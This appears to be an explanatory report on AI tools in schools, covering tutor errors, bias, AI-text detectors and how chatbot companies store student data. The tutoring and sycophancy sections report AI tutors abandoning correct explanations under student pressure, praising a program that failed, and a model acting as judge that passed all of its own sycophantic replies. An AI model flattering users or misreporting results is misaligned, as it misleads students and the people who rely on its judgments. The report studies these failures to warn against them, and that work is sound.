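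Of the 1,170 replies about the task, 17.0% contained a central factual error and 19.7% gave an incorrect instruction. For example, the tutor told a child to use a block that points the character left to make the down arrow work. When another child reported that the program hadn't worked at all, the tutor replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

Before the lessons, a researcher tested the tutor on 24 prepared mistakes, and it missed an existing error in only 15.7% of the relevant replies. The researcher worked in a quiet room and began each conversation by describing the error. The children's remarks had a median length of six words, and the most common was "yes". Jacobs and colleagues also had to use a newer version of the model in class, which may account for some of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the tutor relied more on the user's description than on what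 was on the screen. A student will probably get better help by saying what they did, what they expected and what happened instead.

The tutor's voice gave no sign of these problems, as it sounded natural in 97.9% of replies. Of the children, 39.1% said they trusted its answers to always be correct, although they had seen a video explaining that the answers could be wrong.

Human supervision catches some of these mistakes, but a student at home has nobody to review the AI's messages. In a trial in UK classrooms, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors reviewed messages from LearnLM, Google's model for education, and accepted 74.4% without edits. They may have changed some of the others only for style.

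### Giving way to the student

Sycophancy is particularly harmful in a tutor because students often bring mistaken ideas and want to hear that they are right. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* tested for it in GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 across six school subjects. A simulated student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student then pushed back in one of three ways. GPT-5.2 gave in in 14.2% of these exchanges and Claude in 14.0%, but different kinds of pressure worked on each.

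| What the student does | GPT-5.2 gave way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Cites authority, such as "my notes say I'm right" | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeals to feelings, such as "please don't tell me I'm wrong" | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Uses advanced jargon that doesn't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |

How often each tactic worked also depended on the subject. Appeals to feelings worked on GPT-5.2 in 28.6% of the economics exchanges, and jargon worked on Claude in 30.2% of the chemistry exchanges.

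The overall figure of 14% may be too low. The same two models served as judges, and GPT-5.2 did not mark any of its own replies as sycophantic. People reviewed the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and found 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found 10 sycophantic. If that share held for all the replies the judges had passed, the true rate would be nearer 23%, although 98 is a small sample. These results also mean that a student shouldn't rely on a chatbot to say whether its last answer was too agreeable.

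Students can influence a tool's answer just by mentioning an answer in their question. In *Check My Work?* (2025), the small model GPT-4.1-nano was up to 15% more accurate when the question mentioned the right answer, and less accurate when it mentioned a wrong one. More capable models shifted less. Students who have already worked out an answer can avoid this by leaving it out of the question and comparing the two answers afterwards.

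### When only the student's background changes

Researchers test for bias by giving an AI tool the same student work with different descriptions of the student. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four models comment on 600 essays by American eighth-graders. The models, all fairly old by now, were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama. When the prompt described the student as Black or Hispanic, as an English learner or as having a learning disability, the comments often contained more praise and less substantive criticism. Such comments give those students less help in improving their essays, though they may seem kind.

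The effects were smaller and less consistent when Tan and colleagues gave the models only a name, such as Lakisha, Juan or Emily. But *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that even replacing "he" with "she" in an essay had small to medium effects on the AI feedback.

There is also some evidence on how AI tools mark students' work, mostly from older models. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores when the student's stated race, social class or type of school changed. That model is long out of date, so the result doesn't show how current marking tools perform, but it is a reason to test them.

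*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) compared five models as tutors on maths, physics and chemistry questions. Each model taught the same simulated student, and only the description given to the tutor changed. The researchers measured the gap between two groups on a scale where 0 means no consistent difference and 1 means every difference goes the same way. They treated a gap of 0.10 as large enough to matter.

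The student's first language and immigration background produced the largest gaps in teaching, mostly in physics. The first-language gap in physics was 0.281 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.206 for GPT-5-mini. These figures average the size of the differences across several teaching behaviours, regardless of direction, so they show that each tutor treated the groups differently but not which group it taught better. The students were also simulated, and real students may respond differently.

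Using a stronger model or one made for teaching did not solve the problem. A small general model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, had the smallest gaps, but its gap reached 0.205 when Zhao and colleagues gave it only a name. Another of the five models, a version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training as a tutor, had a larger gap for first language than the original model in all three subjects. In maths, the gap doubled from 0.069 to 0.144.

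Teachers who use a marking or feedback tool should leave out students' names and any labels describing their backgrounds. If a student needs simpler language, the teacher can ask for it without telling the tool why. This helps only partly because, as *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, the way a student writes can reveal their background. Teachers should therefore mark a sample of essays themselves before looking at the AI marks, then check whether the two sets of marks differ mainly for one group of students.

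### Detectors of AI-written text

Writing style causes even more trouble with AI detectors. A detector can't reconstruct how someone wrote an essay, so it measures features of the finished text. Some detectors calculate how predictable the words are to a language model and treat very predictable writing as a sign of AI. Others are trained on large collections of human and AI texts. The detector turns its measurements into a score, and the vendor or the school sets the score that triggers a warning.

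An AI detector's score can be ambiguous. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) asks what "98% AI-generated" means. It could be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. A teacher would have good reason to respond differently to each.

To measure false accusations, researchers run AI detectors on texts that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. *Style as a Confound* (2026) did this with academic texts from 2018 to 2022. Some detectors wrongly flagged less than 1% of them as AI-written, while others flagged nearly all. The detectors that relied on how predictable the words were did worst.

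A detector's false positive rate also depends on which results count as a positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on old application essays. Both rarely labeled a human essay "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted its "mixed" label and accepted lower confidence.

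*Who Wrote This?* recounts the best-known warning about non-native writers, a 2023 study in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, and at least one detector flagged 89 of the 91. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays look more human to the detectors. The sample was small and detectors have changed since, but a school with many non-native writers should ask a vendor for recent results on such students.

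Even a low error rate produces false accusations when a school checks many essays. Turnitin, a widely used detector, reports that it wrongly flags less than 1% of documents, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). At a rate of 1%, a school that checks 1,000 essays that students wrote themselves would see about 10 flagged. If 100 students wrote ten each and the errors fall at random, almost 10% of the students would get at least one false flag. A detector with the error rate from the 2023 test would flag 613 of the 1,000 essays.

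The chance that a flagged student cheated also depends on how many students cheat. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 10 honest essays and catches 80% of those written by AI. If AI wrote another 50 essays, the detector catches 40 of them, and 10 of the 50 flagged essays, or one in five, are honest. If AI wrote only 10, the same detector catches 8, and 10 of the 18 flagged essays, more than half, are honest.

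Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that they do much worse on short texts and do poorly on essays that a person and an AI tool wrote together. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) says that commercial detectors often flag students who used AI for help with their own work as well as those who had it write everything. Some students run AI text through "humanizers", programs designed to fool detectors.

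Given these error rates, a school should not punish anyone based on a score. A score may justify a teacher asking the student to explain the argument and show earlier drafts. Honest students should keep their drafts or write in a program that saves a version history, since either is better evidence than a second detector's result.

### Why strength is so uneven

By late 2026 AI had produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Yet it can still miss a child's mistake in a program that draws a square.

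This is partly because "AI" covers many models of different strength. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a flagship model called Sol, a lower-cost one called Terra and the cheapest, Luna. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), free and paying users of ChatGPT got different models from 6 August. OpenAI also had two versions of Sol in use at once, which it identified by month. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI said that a smaller model took over once a user reached a usage limit. A student who reached the limit could then get a weaker answer from the same chatbot.

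Smaller models often make more mistakes. In Naser's test, GPT-5-nano invented 23.3% of its references, about twice the rate of the larger GPT-5-mini. Vendors of classroom products pay for the computing behind every answer, so they have a reason to choose cheaper models. A product's name may not show which model it uses, so schools should ask, and should also ask how they will find out if the model changes.

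An AI tool's accuracy depends as much on the task as on the model. When a model writes a mathematical proof, a checking program rejects any faulty step, so the model can try again until the proof works. An AI tutor's reply usually reaches the student without such a check. A theorem is also stated precisely, while a child may say only "it doesn't work", and the tutor then has to work out the problem from a screen.

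### What one success or failure shows

One success shows that a tool can do a task, but is little evidence of how reliably it does so. If a tutor makes a factual error in 17% of its replies, as in the Scratch lessons, and the errors are independent, a student will still get five replies in a row without one about 39% of the time. Even 20 correct answers in a row are weak reassurance, because a tool that gets 14% of such questions wrong would still get 20 in a row right about one time in twenty. A tool that succeeds on a hard task may also fail on an easier one.

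A failure shows that one version of a tool can make a particular mistake. That is reason enough to check similar answers, but it does not show that the tool fails often or that other tools make the same mistake.

Gecker and Bynum report that the map in the South Carolina demonstration also had the word "Africa" where Libya should be, and that dozens of other names were misspelt or gibberish. The instructor, Amanda Bickerstaff of the training organisation AI For Education, recommended the demonstration to teachers who want children not to trust AI tools too much. It was a fair test of the tool used, which the article doesn't name.

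The demonstration may fail with another tool, or with the same one after an update. OpenAI was advertising a new image tool, ChatGPT Images 2.5, by September 2026. If a teacher promises a ridiculous map and the class gets a good one, students may conclude that the warnings about AI are out of date. Drawing a map of Africa is also a different task from answering questions about it, so a chatbot that writes "Sopth" on a map may well be able to list every African country correctly.

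Teachers can avoid this by trying the demonstration beforehand with the tool their students use, and by telling the class the tool's name and the date. Students can then compare the map with an atlas. If the map is correct, the teacher can ask the tool for something harder, such as five recent articles on a local subject, and have the class try to find them.

### Does AI lack critical thinking and originality?

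The 2026 framework's statement that AI lacks critical thinking and originality has the same problem. In the German edition, the OECD and European Union count creativity and critical thinking among clearly human abilities. They add that AI output may seem original but is based on training data and what the user typed, and that AI systems work without consciousness, understanding or intent.

If the statement is about what AI can produce, it is out of date. A proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1859 is original by any ordinary standard. A mathematician guided part of the work, so not all of the originality was the AI's.

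The statement can also be read as a claim about what happens inside the system. In that case, critical thinking requires a mind that understands a claim and cares whether it is true, and originality requires an intention to say something new. A proof doesn't settle whether AI has such a mind or intention, so someone who holds this view can accept every recent result and still agree with the framework's wording.

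The second reading is defensible but gives students little practical help, because a system without understanding could still be right nearly every time. Students are also likely to read the statement the first way and underestimate the tools. Teachers could say instead that AI can produce original work but doesn't criticise reliably. For example, an AI tutor may drop a correct explanation because a student says "my notes say I'm right".

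### Teenagers' accounts and parental controls

A tool could do well on all the tests described so far, which concern schoolwork, and still be unsafe for a teenager who wants comfort or personal advice. The OECD and European Union cite a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit, in which 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions. Some had chosen to talk about something serious with an AI tool instead of a person, and some had told it personal information. The OECD and European Union warn that companions can produce unsuitable content or advice with harmful consequences, but the survey does not show how often this happens.

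Children also talk to homework tools about personal matters. In the Scratch lessons, Jacobs and colleagues counted 100 social remarks to the tutor, including questions about whether it had a family. These remarks show curiosity more than emotional reliance. The tutor was never offensive, but these were supervised lessons of about 45 minutes, so they are little evidence of what a tutor might say to a lonely teenager using it alone. GPT-5.2 gave way most often when students appealed to its sympathy, which is also a concern, though the benchmark tested only school subjects.

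To test a chatbot's safety, auditors need to open accounts that give a teenager's age and hold long conversations as well as ask single questions. They should count harmful replies and note whether the chatbot directs the user to a person who can help. They then need to repeat the conversations with parental controls switched on, rather than rely on the company's description of those controls, and try the obvious ways around them, such as logging out or opening a second account with a false age.

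Unless parents have seen results of this kind for the tool their child uses, they should assume that the controls lower the risk by an unknown amount. Controls on one account don't apply to other chatbots. Parents can sit down with their child, confirm that the account has the right age, and see how the chatbot answers a few personal questions. Good answers don't prove that the chatbot is safe, so it is just as important that the child knows which adult to turn to.

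### Checks that match the error

Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a weak check because the question may pressure it into abandoning a correct answer. Repeating the original question in a new conversation works better, especially for references. *GhostCite* found that models repeat real citations more consistently than invented ones. In Naser's test, 88.9% of references that a model gave at least twice were real, as were 95.6% of those that at least three models gave. For an important title, though, checking a library catalogue is quicker and more reliable.

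| Possible error | Check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Invented book or article | Search for the exact title and author in a library catalogue | A real book that doesn't support the claim |
| Real source, wrong claim | Open the source and find the passage | Mistakes in the source itself |
| Wrong or outdated fact | Look it up in a dated source that isn't an AI answer | Facts the student never thought to doubt |
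| Wrong hint or missed mistake | Run the program, or put the answer back into the equation | A right answer reached by faulty reasoning |
| Sycophancy | Ask again in a new conversation, without giving your own answer | An error the model makes every time |
| Biased marks or comments | Remove names and labels, and mark a sample before seeing the AI marks | Background revealed by writing style, and the teacher's own bias |
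| False accusation by a detector | Look at drafts and version history, and ask the student to explain the work | Honest students who kept no drafts |
| Harmful personal advice | Try the child's account together, and take serious questions to a trusted adult | Conversations on other accounts or chatbots |

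## What happens to the data users enter

What happens to the data a student enters into a chatbot depends largely on the type of account. With a consumer account, which a person opens alone under the company's ordinary terms, the company can usually train its models on the conversation unless the user switches this off. With an education account, which a school supplies under a contract, the company usually can't, but the school's administrators may be able to read the conversation. Companies also revise their terms often, so any claim about them needs a date. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists seven sets of changes, some of them minor, between December 2024 and July 2026.

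### One message, step by step

Suppose the fourteen-year-old uploads a draft of the Roman essay to ChatGPT from a consumer account and asks for comments. The student's name, the teacher's name and the school are at the top of the page. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (18 May 2026 version), the company collects the prompt and the file, and it already has the student's name, contact details and date of birth from the account. The browser or app also automatically sends the time, the type of device and the IP address, a network address that OpenAI uses to work out the student's general location.

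Google collects more through its consumer chatbot, Gemini. According to the *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, dated 13 October 2026, the data include the answers Gemini generates and, in the mobile app, can include contacts, call and message logs, a list of installed apps and what is on the screen.

The message then travels to the vendor's servers. With ChatGPT, the vendor is also the model developer, but the vendors of many school products send the message on to a separate developer, such as OpenAI, so both companies may have a copy. OpenAI's public privacy policy does not cover data the company processes for business customers such as these vendors, because separate agreements cover it. A parent who wants to know how a homework app that runs on an OpenAI model handles data should therefore ask the app's vendor.

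Subcontractors also handle some of the data. OpenAI's include companies that provide hosting, customer support, safety services, web analytics and search, and they may use the data only on OpenAI's instructions. This arrangement doesn't cover apps that users connect to a chatbot, which have their own terms. Google warns that the creator of an app built in Gemini's Canvas feature can see whatever users share with the app and save it elsewhere.

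The company also keeps logs of activity and monitors content for misuse. At Google, human reviewers read some consumer chats to rate Gemini's answers and suggest better ones. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this step alone doesn't remove names in the text, such as a name at the top of an essay. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Users can keep future chats out of this kind of review by switching off the Keep activity setting, though human reviewers may still help with safety checks.

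OpenAI may train its models on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated on 13 March 2026. Before training, it tries to reduce the personal information in them. Opting out applies only to new conversations.

Even then, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button can undo the choice. If a user rates an answer, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. When a user with Keep activity off sends feedback, Google also collects the last 24 hours of that user's chats and can keep them for up to three years. Students should learn that rating one answer can also share the rest of the conversation or other recent chats. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, effective 8 October 2025, the company also trains on chats it has flagged for safety review, whatever the user's setting.

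### Why deleting a chat does not delete every copy

When a user deletes a chat in ChatGPT, it disappears from the account at once. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. If a student uploaded an essay to the chat, the essay may remain after the chat is deleted, because ChatGPT can save files separately in a library. The student has to delete the file there as well.

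OpenAI also makes an exception for chats that it has already de-identified by removing the link to the account. This protects the student from anyone who looks up the account, but if the student asks for deletion, the company may be unable to tell which copy is theirs.

Human review creates another lasting copy. Google deletes consumer Gemini chats after 18 months by default, and users can change this to 3 or 36 months or turn automatic deletion off. But if a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it.

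Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says that the company ordinarily keeps a deleted conversation from a consumer account for 30 days. If the user has allowed training, Anthropic may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years. If its automated systems flag a chat as breaking the rules, it keeps the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

OpenAI and Google keep less data from temporary chats than from regular ones. OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days, Google keeps one for 72 hours, and neither company uses these chats for training. Temporary chats are a good choice for questions the user would rather keep out of the chat history, but the company still receives the text.

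Data that a company has already used in training are much harder to remove. Each of a model's weights reflects an enormous number of texts, so no engineer can pick out the student's essay and erase it. The sure way to remove its influence is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to do for one essay. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods, which adjust an existing model so that it behaves as if it had never processed a given text, but proving that nothing remains is difficult. Anthropic tells users that if they switch training off, their data will still be in models it has already trained and in training runs under way.

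A model is unlikely to repeat one student's essay word for word, because models mostly memorise text that appeared many times in training. But the student can't later undo a decision to allow training on the essay, so it makes sense to choose the training setting before the first conversation.

### Consumer and education accounts

The two kinds of account can look almost identical on screen. The differences are in documents that few users open. Examples are OpenAI's *Teacher Access Terms*, for its free ChatGPT for Teachers, and Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers*, an undated page about a similar offer that runs until 30 July 2028. Google describes how Gemini works with school and business accounts on a page updated on 6 October 2026.

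| Account | Terms | Training on chats | How long chats last | Who else may see them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, consumer | OpenAI, 18 May 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | OpenAI's service providers, on its instructions |
| ChatGPT for Teachers | OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | No | Until the user deletes them or the workspace's own policy removes them | The school; some OpenAI staff and contractors |
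| Gemini, consumer | Google, 13 October 2026 | Yes, if Keep activity is on | 18 months by default; up to three years if reviewed | Human reviewers, for some chats |
| Gemini, school account | Google, 6 October 2026 | Not without permission | 18 months by default; the school can choose 3 or 36 | School administrators |
| Claude, consumer | Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years if the user allows training | An organisation's administrator, if the account uses its email address |
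| Claude for Teachers | Anthropic, undated | No | Until the teacher or district deletes them | The district, if it has set up the account and switched on access |

Microsoft makes a similar distinction. In 2025 it could train on conversations in the consumer version of its chatbot, Copilot, unless users opted out, but it promised not to train its foundation models on what people typed into Copilot Chat with work and school accounts.

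The age limits differ more. The fourteen-year-old can have a consumer ChatGPT account with a parent's permission, since OpenAI's minimum age is 13, but not a consumer Claude account, because Anthropic's is 18. Google opened the Gemini app to school users of all ages in June 2025 (Google, *The Gemini app is now available to all education users*, 2025). OpenAI's contracts with schools can still require a parent's or guardian's consent. In a student data agreement that OpenAI signed in December 2025, the customer promises not to let minors use the service without it (OpenAI, 2025).

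A product's name can mislead parents. ChatGPT for Teachers and Claude for Teachers are only for staff, so a school that has one of them may not have given its students accounts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a version for learning outside the classroom, so a teenager who uses it is not on a school-managed account. One Google login can fall under two sets of terms. Gemini and Docs are core services covered by the school terms, but Google classes YouTube and Maps as additional services designed for consumers, even when a student opens them with a school account.

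An education account protects students much better from the company than from the school. Since June 2026, schools have been able to set retention rules for the Gemini app in Vault, a Google tool for keeping and searching records. Google (2026) explains that if a student deletes a conversation covered by such a rule or a legal hold, it disappears from the student's view but stays fully visible to Vault administrators. A rule can last indefinitely, so schools can keep conversations beyond the 36-month maximum on Google's privacy page. Schools may have good reasons to do this, such as investigating bullying or a threat to a child. But a student who tells a school chatbot about trouble at home should know beforehand that an adult at school may be able to read the conversation, even after the student deletes it.

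A company that promises not to train on users' data may still let people read it. OpenAI doesn't train on ChatGPT for Teachers conversations by default. But according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teachers*, authorised employees can read stored conversations for engineering support, investigations of abuse and legal compliance, and outside contractors can read them to check for misuse. Schools should therefore ask both whether a company trains on users' data and who can read it.

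A company that makes AI tools only for schools, such as MagicSchool, may rely on another developer's model, so it is even more important for schools to ask which developer receives the prompts, whether either company may train on them, how long each keeps them and who can read them. A school can also ask for rights that other schools already have. Under the Claude for Teachers terms, for example, Anthropic gives notice before it adds a subcontractor that will process data, allows 15 days for objections, and lets districts audit its controls once a year.

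### A report on a named pupil

Suppose a teacher in the United States has to write a report on Daniel, a seventh-grader with epilepsy and a reading disability who joined the school in March. The teacher wants help turning rough notes into clear paragraphs and has a psychologist's assessment that would be useful to attach.

If the teacher uses a consumer ChatGPT account, the notes and the assessment go to a company that the school has no contract with. They are stored in the teacher's personal account, where the school can't see or delete them, and OpenAI may use them for training unless the teacher has opted out. If Daniel's parents ask the school for everything it holds on him, the school may not know that this copy exists. If the teacher changes jobs, the copy stays in the teacher's account. A temporary chat would keep the data out of training and store it for less time, but it would still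 disclose Daniel's medical details to an outside company without the school's approval.

With ChatGPT for Teachers, the data belong to the school, which can access or delete them. OpenAI may use them only to provide the service, obey the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. Teachers need their school's authorisation to accept the terms, and by accepting they declare that they have it. A teacher who clicks "agree" without checking may therefore be making a false statement. Anthropic explicitly tells teachers with individual accounts to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorised them to decide how to use that information.

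The ChatGPT for Teachers terms also prohibit teachers from using output about a person for any purpose that could have a legal or material effect on that person, and OpenAI gives educational decisions as an example. A report on special needs may determine how much support Daniel gets. Asking the tool to tidy up the report's sentences is probably acceptable if the teacher checks every one, but asking it what support Daniel needs and acting on the answer appears to break the terms.

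Many teachers would remove Daniel's name, which prevents anyone from finding the report by searching for "Daniel" and keeps a stranger from immediately knowing whom it describes, but anyone who knows the school may still recognise him. Suppose the school has 200 seventh-graders, of whom one in twenty joined during the year and one in a hundred has epilepsy. If the two facts are unrelated, one pupil in 2,000 has both, so there is only about a one-in-ten chance that another seventh-grader fits the description. The teacher's account may be registered to a school email address, which reveals the school, and the attached assessment probably has Daniel's name and date of birth on every page.

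Data can still identify someone after their name is removed, and both American and European law recognise this. Under the US student records law, information identifies a student if a reasonable person in the school community could work out who it is about. European law treats data without a name as personal data if someone could reasonably identify the person by combining the data with other information.

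A safer method is to leave Daniel out of the prompt. The teacher can ask for a structure for such a report, or for three ways to explain that a pupil reads more accurately in short sessions, and then add Daniel's details in the school's system. This takes a little longer, but it works with any account and doesn't depend on a company keeping its promises.

### Who may consent, see the data or have them deleted

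Whether parents can approve or refuse a particular use of their child's data depends on the country, the child's age and whether the school or the family set up the account.

The main US law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers schools that receive federal education funding. A school normally needs a parent's written consent to disclose a student's records. It can share them without consent with a contractor that does work the school's own staff would otherwise do, if the school directly controls how the contractor uses the records. This is why OpenAI's teacher terms describe the company as a "School Official". Sharing records through a teacher's consumer account would almost certainly not qualify, because the school has no control over the account.

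The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to protect the data of children under 13. Amendments to its rule took effect in June 2025, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of them. Companies now need separate parental consent before they disclose a child's data to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, says that disclosing data to train AI is not integral. Companies also can't keep children's data indefinitely. The FTC has long allowed schools to consent on parents' behalf when a service collects data only for educational purposes. It proposed adding this to the rule but left it out of the final version, so the practice still depends on FTC guidance.

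| Law | Who may consent | Who may see the data | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA (US) | A parent, or the student from age 18 or in higher education; the school can use a contractor without consent | The same people, through the school, within 45 days | No general right, but they can ask for corrections |
| COPPA (US, under 13) | A parent, or the school for educational purposes only | A parent | A parent can require it |
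| GDPR (EU) | For online services that rely on consent, the child from an age between 13 and 16 set by each country, and otherwise a parent | The child, or a parent on the child's behalf, usually within a month | Yes, with exceptions, for example for some public duties |
| UK GDPR | As in the EU, with the age set at 13 | As in the EU | As in the EU |

Neither US law gives the fourteen-year-old's family a general right to have homework chats deleted. COPPA no longer applies at that age, and FERPA mainly covers access and correction. The company's own terms, state law or the school's contract may give them more rights. US special education law gives Daniel's parents the additional right to ask the school to destroy the personal information in his special education records once it no longer needs that information to provide services. The school may keep basic facts such as grades and attendance.

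European schools often process pupils' data without relying on consent. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, and a pupil who needs a tool for class can't easily refuse it. State schools can usually rely on their public duties instead, so a parent's refusal to sign a form may not stop the school from using the data. The school must still explain what it does with the data and why. The GDPR gives health information extra protection.

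The GDPR also gives individual users more rights against the company. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 4 June 2026, lists rights of access, correction and deletion, and a right to object when the company relies on its "legitimate interests", as it does to train its models. OpenAI's US policy lists similar rights that users may have, depending on where they live.

England's Department for Education advises more caution than American vendors do. Its 2025 policy paper on generative AI recommends that schools keep personal data out of these tools. If using such data is strictly necessary, the school must make sure that the product and its own procedures comply with data protection law. OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for Teachers as a place to work with student data. A teacher in England who follows American advice could therefore go against national guidance.

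Parents who want to get data from an education account should start with the school. If a parent writes to Anthropic about data in Claude for Teachers, the company forwards the request to the teacher or district. The holder of a consumer account can use the settings or write to the company directly.

### Audits and breaches

Contracts and policies are promises, so it helps to compare them with what researchers have observed. Some auditors read privacy policies for missing or vague terms, while others run an app and record which outside servers it contacts. In 2022, Human Rights Watch examined more than 160 products that governments had recommended for online learning during the pandemic and found that 89% handled data in ways that risked or violated children's rights. Many sent data to advertising companies. The same year, Internet Safety Labs, a US non-profit, tested apps used in American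 schools and found that 96% shared children's data with third parties.

Both studies are older than most AI learning tools, and "third parties" can include a harmless hosting company as well as an advertiser. Their main lesson is that a school's recommendation doesn't show that anyone checked an app's data practices. Traffic tests can reveal what leaves a student's tablet, but not what the vendor's server then sends to a model developer, and this limitation matters more with AI. To find out what the server sends, a school needs the contract, an audit of the vendor's systems or both.

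In the best-known recent breach, an attacker used a stolen login to enter a support portal run by PowerSchool, whose software many North American schools use for student records. The December 2024 attack did not involve chatbots. The stolen data included names, addresses and birth dates and, for some people, Social Security numbers and medical information. The attacker claimed to have data on about 62 million students and more than 9 million teachers. PowerSchool paid a ransom in return for the attacker's promise to delete the data. In May 2025, several school districts received new extortion demands over the same stolen data.

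An education account would not have prevented this theft, because PowerSchool was already working for the schools under contract. Good terms can stop a company from training on student data, but they don't protect the data from thieves, and a system that serves thousands of schools is an attractive target. The best protection against theft is to collect less data and delete it sooner. Schools should consider this before they connect an AI tool to all their student records, because the tool could then expose all of them.

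### Shared links

Users have also exposed chats themselves, often without realising it. ChatGPT lets people share a conversation through a link. In 2025 it also offered an option to make shared chats discoverable by search engines, and that summer journalists found thousands of them through Google, some about health and family problems. OpenAI removed the option soon afterwards. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 shared conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

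In both cases, users had clicked a share button, but many probably thought that only the person with the link would see the chat. Students often share chats for group work, so they should treat such a link as a public web page. It is safer to copy the useful paragraph into a document that only the group can open. Anyone who has shared a private conversation should delete the link, though someone may already have saved a copy.

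### The court order to keep deleted chats

A court can require a company to keep conversations that users have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI over copyright, and in 2025 a federal court in New York ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence, including deleted ones. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI argues against the order and says it covered Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, as well as most businesses that built products on its models. OpenAI says the order did not cover ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions.

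Besides students' own accounts, the order could therefore cover a homework app built on an OpenAI model, unless the vendor had a special agreement under which OpenAI stored nothing.

OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025. In October, the company reported that it still held a limited set of data from April to September 2025, in a separate system open only to a small legal and security team. If a student deleted a chat in May 2025, expecting it to be gone in 30 days, OpenAI may have kept a copy for much longer. The company had always made an exception to deletion for legal duties, but few users would have expected one lawsuit to suspend deletion for so many people.

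A separate dispute concerned 20 million chats that OpenAI had to hand over. They were picked at random from December 2022 to November 2024, again excluding Edu accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). These chats predate the period of the preservation order, so they were not the ones OpenAI had kept because of it. The district court upheld the demand in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

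The judge who first ordered the handover had considered users' privacy and found three safeguards sufficient, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting how the parties could use the material. In March 2026 the same judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

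The risk to any one student from this case is small. The lawyers want to know whether ChatGPT reproduced news articles and books, and the court has limited what they can do with the chats. But removing identifying details from 20 million conversations is difficult for the same reason as removing Daniel's name, because people can describe themselves in ways that no program recognises as identifying. The case is also the clearest evidence so far that the type of account matters, since both the preservation order and the sample excluded ChatGPT Edu. A court could still order a school or its vendor to keep records in another case.

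### Who should be responsible

UNESCO expects students to make sure that others handle their data only with their informed consent. Critics of AI literacy object that this shifts responsibility from companies and governments to people with little power. A fourteen-year-old can't negotiate with OpenAI, see where a message goes after it leaves the phone or check that a deleted chat is gone. Lessons on privacy settings may even help companies, because if something goes wrong, the company can say the user should have known better.

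The terms support much of this objection. When Anthropic introduced its training setting in 2025, existing users had to choose whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude after 8 October (*Updates to our Consumer Terms*, 2025). They could refuse training, but they couldn't negotiate anything else. Teachers who sign up for ChatGPT for Teachers have to confirm that they have their school's authorisation, and the school is responsible for any legally required notices and permissions. As far as the law allows, OpenAI limits its own liability to $100 or the amount the teacher paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, which comes to $100 for a free product.

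Users decide what to enter, and this is the only protection that doesn't depend on anyone else. A company can't leak, train on or hand over a medical detail that nobody typed. The habit of leaving such details out also stays useful longer than knowledge of settings, which companies rename and move. Students can learn it by removing personal details from a prompt before they send it. For example, they can delete the heading from an essay on Rome and ask only about the argument.

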